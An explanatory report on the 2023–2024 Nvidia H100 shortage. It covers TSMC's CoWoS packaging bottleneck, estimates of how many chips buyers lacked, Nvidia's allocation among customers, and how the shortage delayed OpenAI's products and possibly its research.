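# Did the 2023–2024 AI chip shortage slow frontier AI progress?

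## What was the 2023–2024 AI chip shortage?

The AI chip shortage of 2023–2024 was a period of about a year in which buyers ordered far more of Nvidia's H100 processors than Nvidia and its suppliers could deliver. Nvidia designs the chips on which most AI developers train their models, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Demand jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By August 2023 the largest cloud providers had almost no H100s left for new customers placing large orders, and at the worst point sellers quoted delivery times of up to eleven months. By April 2024 those times had fallen to two or three months.

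During the same months, several developers were trying to match or surpass GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The question is whether the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day and the companies that make them, would have advanced faster with ample chips.

### What the chips do

The H100 and Google's TPU are AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Each entry in the result can be calculated independently of the others, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can work on thousands of entries at once, while an ordinary processor handles a few.

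A single accelerator is still much too slow to train a frontier model. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP), based on the multiples that the research institute Epoch AI uses in its projections to 2030. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% of that rate, one H100 would need about 1,600 years to train GPT-4, and 10,000 of them would need about two months. A single H100 also has too little memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, fills two terabytes, which is 25 times the H100's 80 gigabytes, and training needs additional memory for its working data.

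Developers therefore split each batch of training text among many chips. Each chip works out how the model's parameters should change to reduce the errors on its share. The chips then exchange and combine their results, and the cluster updates the model before moving to the next batch. Because every chip has to wait for this exchange, fast connections between chips matter a great deal. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), a widely read account that draws on conversations with cloud executives and AI founders, reports that companies training language models in 2023 usually asked for servers of eight H100s linked by InfiniBand, a fast type of network. Pascal thought it likely that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on between 10,000 and 25,000 A100s, the H100's predecessor.

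Four terms are needed to discuss the effect of a shortage on developers:

- *Training compute* is the total number of operations that a developer uses to train a model.
- *R&D compute* is the computing power that a developer spends on experiments and training, as opposed to serving users.
- *Inference* is the running of a trained model to answer users.
- An *H100-equivalent* is a unit that expresses any stock of accelerators as the number of H100s with the same computing power.

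The number of H100s that a stock of A100s is equivalent to depends somewhat on the task. Pascal puts the H100 at about 2.3 times the A100's speed in 16-bit training and 3.5 times in 16-bit inference, so 10,000 A100s are equivalent to roughly 4,300 H100s for training and 2,900 for inference. Since R&D and inference mostly run on the same kinds of chip, a company that is short of chips has to ration them between the two. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had indicated by mid-2023 that he would choose more inference capacity if forced to pick, though OpenAI was short of chips for both.

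### From wafer to server

TSMC prints the H100's processor circuits on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, using 4N, a version of its 5-nanometre process reserved for Nvidia. It then cuts the wafer into individual processors, or logic dies. The H100 also uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory companies make by stacking thin memory chips. The only three large HBM suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Pascal believed that SK Hynix supplied all or most of the H100's HBM3, the newest type.

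TSMC joins the logic die and the memory stacks using a form of advanced packaging it calls CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". It sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries very fine wiring, then mounts that layer on a base that connects to a circuit board. Placing them so close together justifies the expense because a logic die can multiply numbers far faster than ordinary memory can supply them. Without this type of packaging, the H100 could hardly reach the memory speeds it needs, as HotHardware's *TSMC Candidly Explains Why It Can't Keep Up* explains. After testing, assemblers put eight finished H100s on one board, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the server around it. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on an August 2023 call that such a system has 35,000 parts, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*.

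All this takes about six months from the start of production to a chip ready for sale. That figure comes from Pascal, who heard it in one conversation and asked readers to confirm it. It roughly matches what C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). He expected production on the new 2-nanometre process to start in the last quarter of 2025 and to bring in meaningful revenue around the end of the first quarter of 2026. He attributed the delay to the time wafers spend in the factory and in later steps. Since that gap is one to two quarters on a more complex process than the H100's, six months looks about right, so even an order to raise output the week after GPT-4's release would have produced no extra chips before September 2023.

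### Why packaging set the limit

TSMC had wafer capacity to spare in 2023. Phones, personal computers and most other markets were weak, and the company expected its revenue for the year to fall by around 10%. Its shipments fell 21%, from 15.3 million wafers in 2022 to 12.0 million in 2023 (*Quarterly Management Report*, 2024). Those totals cover every type of chip, so the lines used for the H100 may still have been full. But Epoch AI estimates that the two million H100s projected for 2024 would take up only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity.

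The most direct evidence is Wei's statement in TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), on 20 July. He told analysts that TSMC had no problem with the "front end", the printing of wafers, but that capacity for CoWoS, a specialised step at the end of the process, was very tight. He said the company found it very hard to meet all of its customers' needs. AI processors of every kind then brought in only about 6% of its revenue.

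Packaging capacity was hard to expand quickly because a plant needs complex equipment from many vendors and workers with special training. TSMC planned to double its CoWoS capacity in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that capacity at 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023, with 33,000 to 35,000 projected for the end of 2024.

The evidence that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was a second bottleneck is good for 2024 but weaker for 2023. HBM makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026, according to Epoch AI, and much of the growth expected in 2024 came from lines that had been making ordinary memory. But when analysts and journalists asked TSMC's executives in 2023 what was holding up AI chips, they named packaging. Memory might well have become the next limit if TSMC had suddenly doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity, and TSMC's statements don't rule that out.

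### How the shortage unfolded

Cloud providers began offering the H100 in spring 2023, with previews for selected customers on Microsoft's Azure from 13 March and on Google Cloud from 10 May. By then, companies that had seen ChatGPT's success were already trying to buy chips to build their own models. Nvidia's revenue nearly doubled in a single quarter, from $7.2 billion in the three months to April to $13.5 billion in the three months to July, according to Nvidia (2023).

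In August, Pascal's contacts told him that Azure and Google Cloud had effectively run out of capacity for customers who wanted hundreds or thousands of H100s, and that Amazon's cloud was close to running out. One supplier had sold out until the end of the year. A start-up that ordered 5,000 could expect most of them in four or five months and the rest by about the sixth month. Some companies ordered chips before they had a use for them because they were afraid of being left without any, which lengthened the queue for everyone else.

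The consultancy Yole Group read Nvidia's results that summer differently, as a sign that supply was not significantly limiting the company. The two views are compatible. Nvidia nearly doubled its sales in three months, which a badly constrained company could not have done, but many customers were still waiting for chips.

TSMC repeatedly pushed back its forecast of when it would catch up with demand. In July 2023 Wei expected the tightness to ease towards the end of 2024. On 6 September Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told the newspaper Nikkei Asia that relief would take a year and a half, which points to early 2025. He said that the shortage was of CoWoS capacity, not AI chips, and that TSMC could support about 80% of what customers needed, according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Prediction* (2023). He blamed a sudden threefold rise in demand for CoWoS, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production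 Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). If both figures are right, TSMC was by then packaging about 2.4 times as much as customers had wanted before the surge. In January 2024 Wei said TSMC was doubling its output that year "and still not enough", and that he expected supply to remain tight into 2025, according to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*.

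By early 2024, the wait for an Nvidia H100 had shortened from between eight and eleven months to three or four, according to analysts at the bank UBS cited in Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months* (2024). By the end of February, some customers who had bought large quantities were reselling H100s, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024). In April, Dell's general manager in Taiwan quoted eight to twelve weeks, the shortest wait yet for the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop* (2024) placed the eleven-month peak about six months earlier, in the autumn of 2023.

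| Date | Quoted wait for an H100 | TSMC's expected date of relief |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | | Towards the end of 2024 |
| September 2023 | | About early 2025 |
| Autumn 2023 | Up to 11 months | |
| January 2024 | | Some time in 2025 or later |
| February 2024 | 3–4 months | |
| April 2024 | 8–12 weeks | |

A quoted wait is roughly the number of unfilled orders divided by the number of chips delivered each month, so it can fall because factories speed up or because buyers stop ordering. Both seem to have happened. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 27% between the quarter that ended in October 2023 and the one that ended in January 2024, according to its *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*. If H100 deliveries grew at a similar rate, a drop in the quoted wait from 8–11 months to 3–4 implies that the number of unfilled orders fell by between a third and two-thirds. This estimate is crude because the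 revenue includes networking equipment and the quotes came from different sellers, but it suggests that part of the 2023 queue was made up of orders that buyers no longer needed to place once they could count on delivery.

Chips were still scarce after the wait for them shortened. On 21 February 2024, Robison (2024) reported in Fortune, in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*, that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to explain how the company could allocate its products fairly. Later that year, TSMC planned to double CoWoS capacity again in 2025 and still expected demand to exceed it, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS*. By then Nvidia was moving to Blackwell, the generation after the H100. The dates 2023–2024 refer only to the queue for the H100. Packaging remained scarce well after that queue had shortened, and in 2026 Wei expected AI chips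 to stay in short supply for years, All About Industries reported.

Nvidia's output grew throughout the shortage. Its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2024 was 409% higher than a year earlier, which Nvidia attributed to larger shipments of H100-generation chips and networking equipment. The 2023 shortage came from a surge in demand that outpaced growing production, not from a fall in what producers could deliver (a supply shock). Developers as a group had far more computing power at the end of the shortage than at the beginning.

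### The shortage as a natural experiment

Nobody can run AI development twice, once with enough chips and once without, so researchers look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes one cause enough for them to study its effect. The textbook case is the London cholera epidemic of 1854. Two companies supplied water to the same districts, but one had recently moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage. The physician John Snow compared deaths among their customers, who otherwise differed little, and found far more among those who drank from the polluted stretch of the Thames.

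Snow's comparison worked because one company's water changed for reasons unrelated to its customers' health, he knew which households received which water, and the other company's customers showed what would have happened without the change. The chip shortage meets each of these conditions less well.

TSMC's packaging capacity in 2023 depended largely on investment decisions made before the AI boom, and no AI developer had chosen it. But chips ran short because AI had just become much more successful, and that success also brought money and talent into the field, which should have sped up progress. Comparing 2023 with 2022 would therefore mix the effect of the shortage with the effect of the added money and talent. Nvidia also decided which customers received chips, so the companies that went short were not a random sample.

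The size of the shortage is also uncertain. Delivery times measure how many months buyers waited, and Liu's 80% is a share of what customers said they needed, which precautionary orders had inflated. Neither gives the number of missing chips, and without that number, a slowdown of a given size is hard to interpret.

The hardest part is estimating what would have happened without the shortage. There was no group of frontier developers with an unaffected chip supply to compare against. Google comes closest because it designs its own accelerators, but those also use CoWoS packaging, which serves virtually everyone in AI and high-performance computing (Shilov, 2023, *TSMC*). Researchers can instead extend earlier trends in training compute, model releases and test scores, and see whether later figures fall below them. This assumes the trends would have continued, and other changes in 2023 or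 2024 could also have affected the figures.

The shortage's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if ChatGPT had set off the same rush of money and orders, but TSMC and the memory makers could have filled the orders without a queue. Even then, a developer who received its chips in late 2023 would have needed time to install them, train on them for some months and test the result before release. Any slowdown from the shortage should therefore appear mainly in the models of 2024, well after the queue was at its longest.

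## How many chips were missing?

In the autumn of 2023, buyers were probably short of 250,000 to 430,000 H100s, about two to five months of Nvidia's output. That range comes from rough accounts of what customers wanted, and the longest waits sellers quoted would imply a larger shortage. The evidence on deliveries is much better and shows that they rose quickly throughout the shortage.

### Supply kept growing

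Epoch AI estimates that the computing power chip makers added each quarter grew about sixfold during 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, *Data Insights*, October 2026).

Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which Epoch AI compiled from the company's earnings reports, gives a more detailed picture. Nvidia can book revenue only after delivery, so these figures reflect deliveries, not orders.

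| Three months to | Data-centre revenue ($ billion) | Change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 3.75 | |
| July 2022 | 3.81 | +2% |
| October 2022 | 3.83 | +1% |
| January 2023 | 3.62 | −5% |
| April 2023 | 4.28 | +18% |
| July 2023 | 10.32 | +141% |
| October 2023 | 14.51 | +41% |
| January 2024 | 18.4 | +27% |
| April 2024 | 22.6 | +23% |
| July 2024 | 26.3 | +16% |

Revenue was flat through 2022 and had barely moved by April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. It then more than doubled in one quarter and kept rising, by a smaller percentage each quarter. Computing power grew somewhat faster than revenue because buyers were moving from the A100 to the H100. One researcher told Pascal that the H100 was up to three times as efficient and cost only 1.5 to 2 times as much.

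### From revenue to chips

Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips it sells each quarter, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. It starts with "compute" revenue, the part of data-centre revenue that excludes networking equipment, and assumes that 95–99% of this is hardware and the rest software and cloud services. It uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split the hardware revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. For the H100 in 2023, that price is between $27,000 and $35,000, with a middle value of about $30,700.

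The same steps give a rough total for 2023. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $47.5 billion in its financial year from February 2023 to January 2024. Replacing January 2024 with January 2023, and counting each month as a third of its quarter's revenue, gives about $42.6 billion for the calendar year. Compute was 82% of data-centre revenue that year, and if 97% of compute revenue came from hardware, Nvidia sold about $33.8 billion of compute hardware. At $30,700 each, that is equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, or between 1.0 and 1.25 million across Epoch AI's price range.

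Some of the money went on A100s, but these cost $10,000 to $15,000 and train models a little under half as fast as H100s, so buyers got roughly the same computing power per dollar. Nvidia also sells some complete servers, and Epoch AI thinks the parts other than chips made up less than 10% of data-centre revenue. Subtracting a tenth leaves 1 million H100-equivalents, a reasonable round figure for Nvidia's output in 2023. This excludes Google's own accelerators.

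The largest source of error is the average chip price, which Epoch AI is less sure of for 2023 than for later years because the shortage itself may have raised it. Epoch AI's totals can be checked against one disclosure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and its successor, the H200) outside China for $100 billion. Epoch AI's model gives a similar number of chips, 4.3 million, but assigns them about $126 billion in revenue, a quarter more than Huang's round number. Because Huang's figures cover three years, they are also of little help in checking the split between years.

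Errors for a single quarter are larger. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the source of these estimates, span a factor of about two. The database spreads each financial quarter's sales evenly over its months, which makes the timing less precise when sales are climbing. It measures computing power by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform, which can differ from real performance. It also counts chips when they are delivered, before developers could use them.

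Epoch AI has separately estimated the total computing power of Nvidia's chips in each quarter. Dividing these estimates by the H100's approximate speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, converts them into H100-equivalents.

| Quarter beginning | Hopper generation (million H100-equivalents) | All Nvidia AI chips (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| April 2023 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
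| July 2023 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| October 2023 | 0.46 | 1.4 |
| January 2024 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| April 2024 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| July 2024 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| October 2024 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

Epoch AI dates each row by the first day of the quarter. If the figures describe the stock on that day, Nvidia had delivered about 900,000 Hopper chips by the start of 2024, which closely matches the revenue estimate. If they describe the end of the quarter, the number for the end of 2023 is only 460,000, about half the revenue estimate. The first reading seems more likely, and the calculations below use it.

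The total stock grew about 1.9-fold during 2023, slower than its average of 2.3-fold a year since 2019. New deliveries rose steeply, but from a low base, and most came late in the year. If the stock had grown at its average rate, it would have reached about 2.2 million H100-equivalents in January 2024 instead of 1.8 million. The gap of roughly 400,000 is one estimate of the missing chips that doesn't depend on what buyers said they wanted. But it assumes that 2023 would otherwise have been an average year, and growth might well have been exceptional after ChatGPT's success if the factories had had enough capacity.

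### What buyers said they wanted

Pascal compiled the best-known estimate of demand, published in *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, from conversations and guesses in August 2023. It comes to about 432,000 H100s, worth about $15 billion at $35,000 each. It includes 50,000 for OpenAI, 30,000 for each of four large cloud providers, 100,000 for smaller providers combined and 10,000 for each of several start-ups.

Pascal warned that the list counted some chips twice, once for the cloud company that would buy them and once for the developer that would rent them. OpenAI, for example, ran on Microsoft's Azure, and Anthropic on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Removing every developer on the list that was likely to rent lowers the total by 112,000 chips, to 320,000. This probably removes too much, because OpenAI alone wanted more chips than the list assigns to Azure.

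The total depends heavily on the figure for Meta. Pascal put Meta at "maybe 25k" but had also heard that it wanted 100,000 or more, and the entries add up to 432,000 only with the higher number. With the lower one, the total is 357,000, or 245,000 after correcting for double counting.

Other errors are harder to quantify. The tally leaves out banks and trading firms, as well as Chinese companies, which would have bought the H800, a version of the H100 made to comply with US export rules. But it counts all the chips that companies wanted to have, including some that had already arrived. It allows about 30,000 for Google Cloud, which already had around 25,000. Pascal also thought the guesses could be "wildly overstated", since many of these companies would upgrade over time instead of buying all at once.

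TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, estimated that the company could support about 80% of what customers needed, which leads to a similar number. If the 1 million H100-equivalents Nvidia delivered in 2023 met 80% of demand, buyers wanted 1.25 million and went without 250,000. Liu was talking about packaging for all of TSMC's customers, so applying his figure to Nvidia is an approximation.

These estimates put the number of missing chips between 250,000 and 430,000. In October 2023 the Nvidia chips in use had the computing power of about 1.4 million H100s, so the missing chips were between 15% and 23% of what buyers would have had without a shortage. That is a substantial fraction, though the number of chips is small by later standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total computing power of AI chips sold by all the large designers at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

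### How long the queue was

Dividing unfilled orders by monthly deliveries gives the waiting time. One million chips a year is about 83,000 a month, so a backlog equal to Pascal's full tally would take 432,000 ÷ 83,000 = 5.2 months to clear.

That overstates the wait, because by autumn Nvidia was delivering far more chips than its average for the year. Dividing the year's 1 million chips in proportion to revenue gives about 114,000 a month from August to October. Revenue rose another 27% in the following quarter, or about 8% a month. If deliveries grew at that rate, Nvidia would have shipped 114,000 chips in the first month, 123,000 in the second and 134,000 in the third, and delivered the full tally early in the fourth.

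| Backlog | Deliveries per month | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 432,000 | 83,000 | 5.2 months |
| 432,000 | 114,000 | 3.8 months |
| 432,000 | 114,000, rising 8% a month | 3.4 months |
| 320,000 | 114,000, rising 8% a month | 2.6 months |
| 245,000 | 114,000, rising 8% a month | 2.1 months |

The longest of these waits is close to the four or five months that Pascal's contacts described in August, but all of them are much shorter than the eight to eleven months that sellers were quoting in the autumn. An eleven-month wait at 83,000 chips a month would mean a backlog of more than 900,000 chips, about twice Pascal's full tally and nearly as many as Nvidia delivered in 2023.

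Precautionary orders probably explain part of the difference. Some may have been for projects planned for 2024, and those chips should not count as missing in 2023.

The calculation also assumes that Nvidia served customers in the order they applied, but according to Pascal, it gave larger allocations to customers it favoured, such as well-known companies and promising start-ups. If half of all deliveries went to favoured customers who could skip the queue, the remaining 57,000 chips a month would take 5.6 months to clear a backlog of 320,000, instead of 2.8. Lead times were also "terrible" for servers with eight H100s and good for those with four, so the quoted wait for the eight-chip server, the most popular product, was longer than the average.

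The wait times sellers quoted therefore applied to ordinary buyers at the back of the queue, and are a poor guide to how long the best-connected developers waited.

### What Nvidia charged

Prices normally indicate how badly buyers want a scarce product, but Nvidia's moved surprisingly little. The H100 had a release price of $34,000 in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). In August 2023, Pascal found single cards selling for $30,000 to $32,000, and servers with eight H100s for $300,000 to $380,000. In May 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight chips in such a server cost only $24,000 each, though Epoch AI found no sign that anyone could buy them separately at that price.

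Prices fell later, and only slightly at first. Epoch AI's middle estimate for the H100 and H200 fell from $30,700 in 2023 to $28,200 in 2024 and $25,600 in 2025. The H200 has more memory and costs more to make, so the H100's own price probably fell faster than this average. In September 2024 the Financial Times quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 after recent cuts. Waits had already shortened by the spring, so the price cuts seem to have come several months later. The approaching Blackwell generation may also have contributed to the cuts.

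Rental prices should respond more quickly because cloud companies set them for each contract, but the evidence is scattered quotes. In 2022 the cloud company CoreWeave offered to reserve H100s from $2.23 an hour, according to the title of an announcement listed in the *‘AI hardware’ directory*. In August 2023 one of Pascal's contacts said Oracle had asked close to $4 an hour for an A100, a slower chip, and that this was nearly twice Google's price for the same hardware and commitment. A gap that wide suggests that customers couldn't simply switch to the cheaper seller. This evidence is weak, though, because CoreWeave's figure was a starting price for advance reservations and the Oracle quote came from one anonymous customer.

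The resale market gives a clearer date for when the shortage eased. The large buyers who resold H100s in February 2024 probably wouldn't have done so if they still expected a long wait for replacements. Without a record of the resale prices, though, these sales don't show how severe the shortage had been.

### Why the shortage was a demand surge

The 2023 shortage came from a surge in demand rather than a supply shock such as a factory fire. Nvidia delivered more chips than before but still couldn't keep up. Its compute revenue in the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion, enough to buy about 900,000 A100s at Epoch AI's prices, or the equivalent of about 390,000 H100s for training. In 2023 it delivered the equivalent of about 1 million H100s. TSMC's packaging lines limited how fast output could grow, but did not reduce it.

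The shortage in 2023 was the difference between the number of chips buyers would have bought and the number they could get. It can't be measured against the previous year's output, because output rose by about 600,000 chips in 2023, which would count as a surplus. That comparison works after a supply shock. If a fire cuts production from 1 million chips to 600,000, then 400,000 are missing.

How many chips buyers would have bought depends on the price. At $10,000 an H100, many more companies would have joined the queue, and at $100,000 there might have been no queue. Any count of missing chips therefore has to assume a price, and the sensible one is the list price Nvidia was charging. The number missing is then the number buyers would have bought at that price if they could have counted on prompt delivery, minus the number Nvidia delivered. The condition about prompt delivery excludes orders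 that customers placed only because they were afraid of running out.

Pascal noted that Nvidia could have raised its prices until the queue disappeared, but had done so only to some extent. On Liu's figure, buyers wanted 25% more chips than they got. If every 10% increase in price cut orders by about 10%, a price of around $38,000 would have cleared the queue. If buyers were half as sensitive to price, it would have taken about $48,000. These estimates are rough and the sensitivities only illustrative, since nobody has measured how AI developers would have responded to higher prices.

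Either price would have cleared the queue, but data centres would have received no more chips that autumn because TSMC could not have packaged more at short notice. The richest buyers would have taken the chips that Nvidia instead allocated to its preferred customers. Developers as a group would have had the same total computing power, so the end of a queue is weak evidence that the field has enough chips.

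## Did the shortage reach the frontier developers?

OpenAI was short of chips in 2023, and the shortage held back several of its products. The evidence that it also held back research is much weaker, and no frontier developer seems to have publicly blamed the shortage for delaying a particular training run. Nvidia favoured the kind of company that builds frontier models, so other buyers waited longest.

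### How Nvidia chose its customers

Nvidia didn't raise prices enough to clear the queue, so it had to decide who got chips. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* gives the most detailed account of how it did this, though the account is second-hand.

Nvidia gave each cloud company an allocation, but it also wanted to know who would use the chips. If Microsoft asked for 10,000 H100s for its Azure cloud in general, they counted against its allocation. If it asked for 10,000 for Inflection, a start-up building its own chatbot, Nvidia might supply them on top of the allocation, provided it liked the customer. A well-known AI developer could therefore bring its cloud provider extra chips. Large orders with more money up front also helped buyers get chips.

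Nvidia had invested in some of the companies it favoured. According to one of Pascal's contacts, these included Inflection and the cloud company CoreWeave, which hosted a large H100 cluster for Inflection. Others believed that Nvidia gave smaller allocations to Amazon and Google because both design competing chips, though Pascal called this speculation.

These estimates are consistent with Nvidia favouring CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave added about 44,000 H100s during 2023, having started the year with 17,000 chips, most of them less powerful. The research firm Omdia put Google's and Amazon's purchases at only 50,000 H100s each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* (2023).

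There are more innocent explanations. Google needed fewer H100s because it had its own TPUs, and CoreWeave had placed a $100 million order early, in the summer of 2022. But that order would have paid for only about 3,300 H100s at roughly $30,700 each, so most of CoreWeave's chips must have come from later orders, when other buyers were queuing too.

### How many chips each company had

Omdia estimated that Microsoft and Meta bought 150,000 H100s each, and that Google, Amazon, Oracle and the Chinese company Tencent bought 50,000 each. Some reports presented these as purchases for a single quarter, and others for all of 2023. The annual reading is more plausible because the six figures add up to 500,000, while Nvidia's revenue in the three months to October 2023 corresponds to only about 340,000 H100-equivalents. Palazzolo (2023), in *All I Want For Christmas is GPUs*, showed Omdia's breakdown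 to chip experts and AI practitioners, who thought it was roughly right.

A second method multiplies each company's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue by Nvidia's output, which was about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2023 and 2.7 million Hopper chips in 2024. Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates into shares of 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google. The estimates are for 2024, so they are less reliable for 2023. This method gives one end of each range below, and Omdia's counts give the other. Omdia's 2024 figures for Microsoft and Meta come from Fortune (2024), and those for Amazon and Google come from Data Center Dynamics.

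| Buyer | Nvidia chips bought in 2023 | Nvidia chips bought in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 150,000–210,000 | 485,000–570,000 |
| Meta | 110,000–150,000 | 220,000–300,000 |
| Amazon | 50,000–80,000 | 200,000–220,000 |
| Google | 50,000–80,000 | 170,000–220,000 |

These ranges show only the gap between two methods' estimates, and the true figures could lie outside them. Meta, for example, said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year.

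The companies that buy chips are often not the ones that use them to build models. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their computing power. Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend content, and Google rents some to outside customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates what each developer could use for its own research and products, whoever owned the chips. The next table gives these estimates in H100-equivalents.

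| Developer | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | 90% range for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | | 420,000 | 214,000–775,000 |
| OpenAI | 103,000 | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 |
| Meta's AI lab | | 248,000 | 124,000–480,000 |
| Anthropic | | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 |
| xAI | | 203,000 | 171,000–237,000 |
| Inflection | 22,000 (expected) | | |

The 2023 figure for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The figure for Inflection comes from its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, who told Pascal in August 2023 that 22,000 H100s would be running by December. Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff in March 2024.

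OpenAI is the only one of these developers to have disclosed its computing capacity year by year. It reported using 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so 0.2 gigawatts would run about 138,000 of them. Epoch AI's estimate is lower because some of OpenAI's chips were older A100s, which do less work per watt. OpenAI rounded its figure to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, and that alone means the true number could be from about 77,000 to 129,000 H100-equivalents.

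The estimate for Google DeepMind is much less certain. Epoch AI puts all of Google's AI chips at about 1.36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, two-thirds of them TPUs. Google hasn't disclosed how it divided them that year, and Epoch AI calls its assumption about DeepMind's share a guess. Even the low end of the range for DeepMind is more than twice what OpenAI had a year earlier. *Nvidia's Plans To Crush Competition* (Patel and Xie, 2023) reports that Google also supplied TPUs to outside developers, including Anthropic. TPUs needed the same scarce packaging as the H100, but Google didn't have to wait for Nvidia to allocate them.

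xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how quickly a rich newcomer could get chips. It was founded in 2023, rented 20,000 H100s from Oracle to train its Grok 2 model, and had 100,000 Hopper chips running in its own data centre by September 2024.

OpenAI's 103,000 H100-equivalents were about 6% of the Nvidia AI chips in use at the start of 2024. Buyers as a whole had 15–23% less computing power than they would have had without the shortage. If OpenAI was short by the same proportion, it lacked between 18,000 and 31,000 H100-equivalents. Its shortage could have been smaller, because of Nvidia's preferences among buyers, or larger, because few companies had as many users. OpenAI's computing power then grew 3.7-fold during 2024, while the total stock of Nvidia chips was growing at about 2.8-fold a year, so OpenAI's share was rising.

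### Delayed products

The most specific evidence of delay comes from a meeting in London in May 2023, where Altman spoke to about 20 developers and start-up founders. One of them, Raza Habib, the chief executive of the start-up Humanloop, wrote up the discussion in *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (2023). Altman told the group that OpenAI was extremely short of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip to which the H100 belongs, and that this was delaying many of its short-term plans. The shortage affected five things:

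- **Reliability.** Customers complained that OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models, was slow and unreliable. Altman blamed most of this on the shortage.
- **Longer context.** Most GPT-4 users could give the model up to 8,000 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). OpenAI had announced a 32,000-token version in March but couldn't offer it widely.
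- **Fine-tuning.** This lets a customer adapt a model by training it further on the customer's own examples.
- **Dedicated capacity.** Customers who committed to spending at least $100,000 could get a private copy of a model, but OpenAI had few chips to set aside for them.
- **Image input.** OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4's ability to interpret images in March, but Altman said it couldn't offer this to everyone until more chips arrived, and expected that to be in 2024.

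Longer context takes more computation because a standard language model compares every token with every token before it. The number of comparisons therefore grows with the square of the length. A 32,000-token text is four times as long as an 8,000-token one and needs about 16 times as many comparisons.

Some of the delay in fine-tuning also came from OpenAI's own methods. The company was not yet using techniques such as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with far less computing power by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest unchanged.

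Habib's notes are one participant's account. Kahn (2023) reported in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* that Habib later took the post down at OpenAI's request, and that neither he nor the company immediately answered questions about it. The removal suggests that the remarks weren't a planned publicity message. Still, Altman was talking to customers unhappy with the service, and a worldwide shortage was a more comfortable explanation than poor planning.

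The delays were fairly short. OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 to developers in August 2023. It began offering image input to paying ChatGPT users that autumn and to developers in November, about eight months after the March demonstration but earlier than Altman had forecast. Safety testing may explain part of that gap. In November OpenAI also introduced a version of GPT-4 that could handle 128,000 tokens. A week later Altman paused new subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, because usage had outgrown the company's capacity. OpenAI reopened them in December.

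Almost all of these delays concern inference. They kept customers from using everything GPT-4 could do, but did not make the model less capable. They may have mattered more for competition. Kahn reported that the shortage threatened OpenAI's early lead because Google and smaller rivals were releasing competing services.

### Delayed experiments

Although Altman would have chosen more inference capacity if forced to pick, OpenAI doesn't seem to have left research short of computing power for long. Epoch AI estimates that R&D used more of the company's computing power than inference did in 2024, and about half of it in 2025. There is no comparable estimate for 2023, when the shortage was at its worst.

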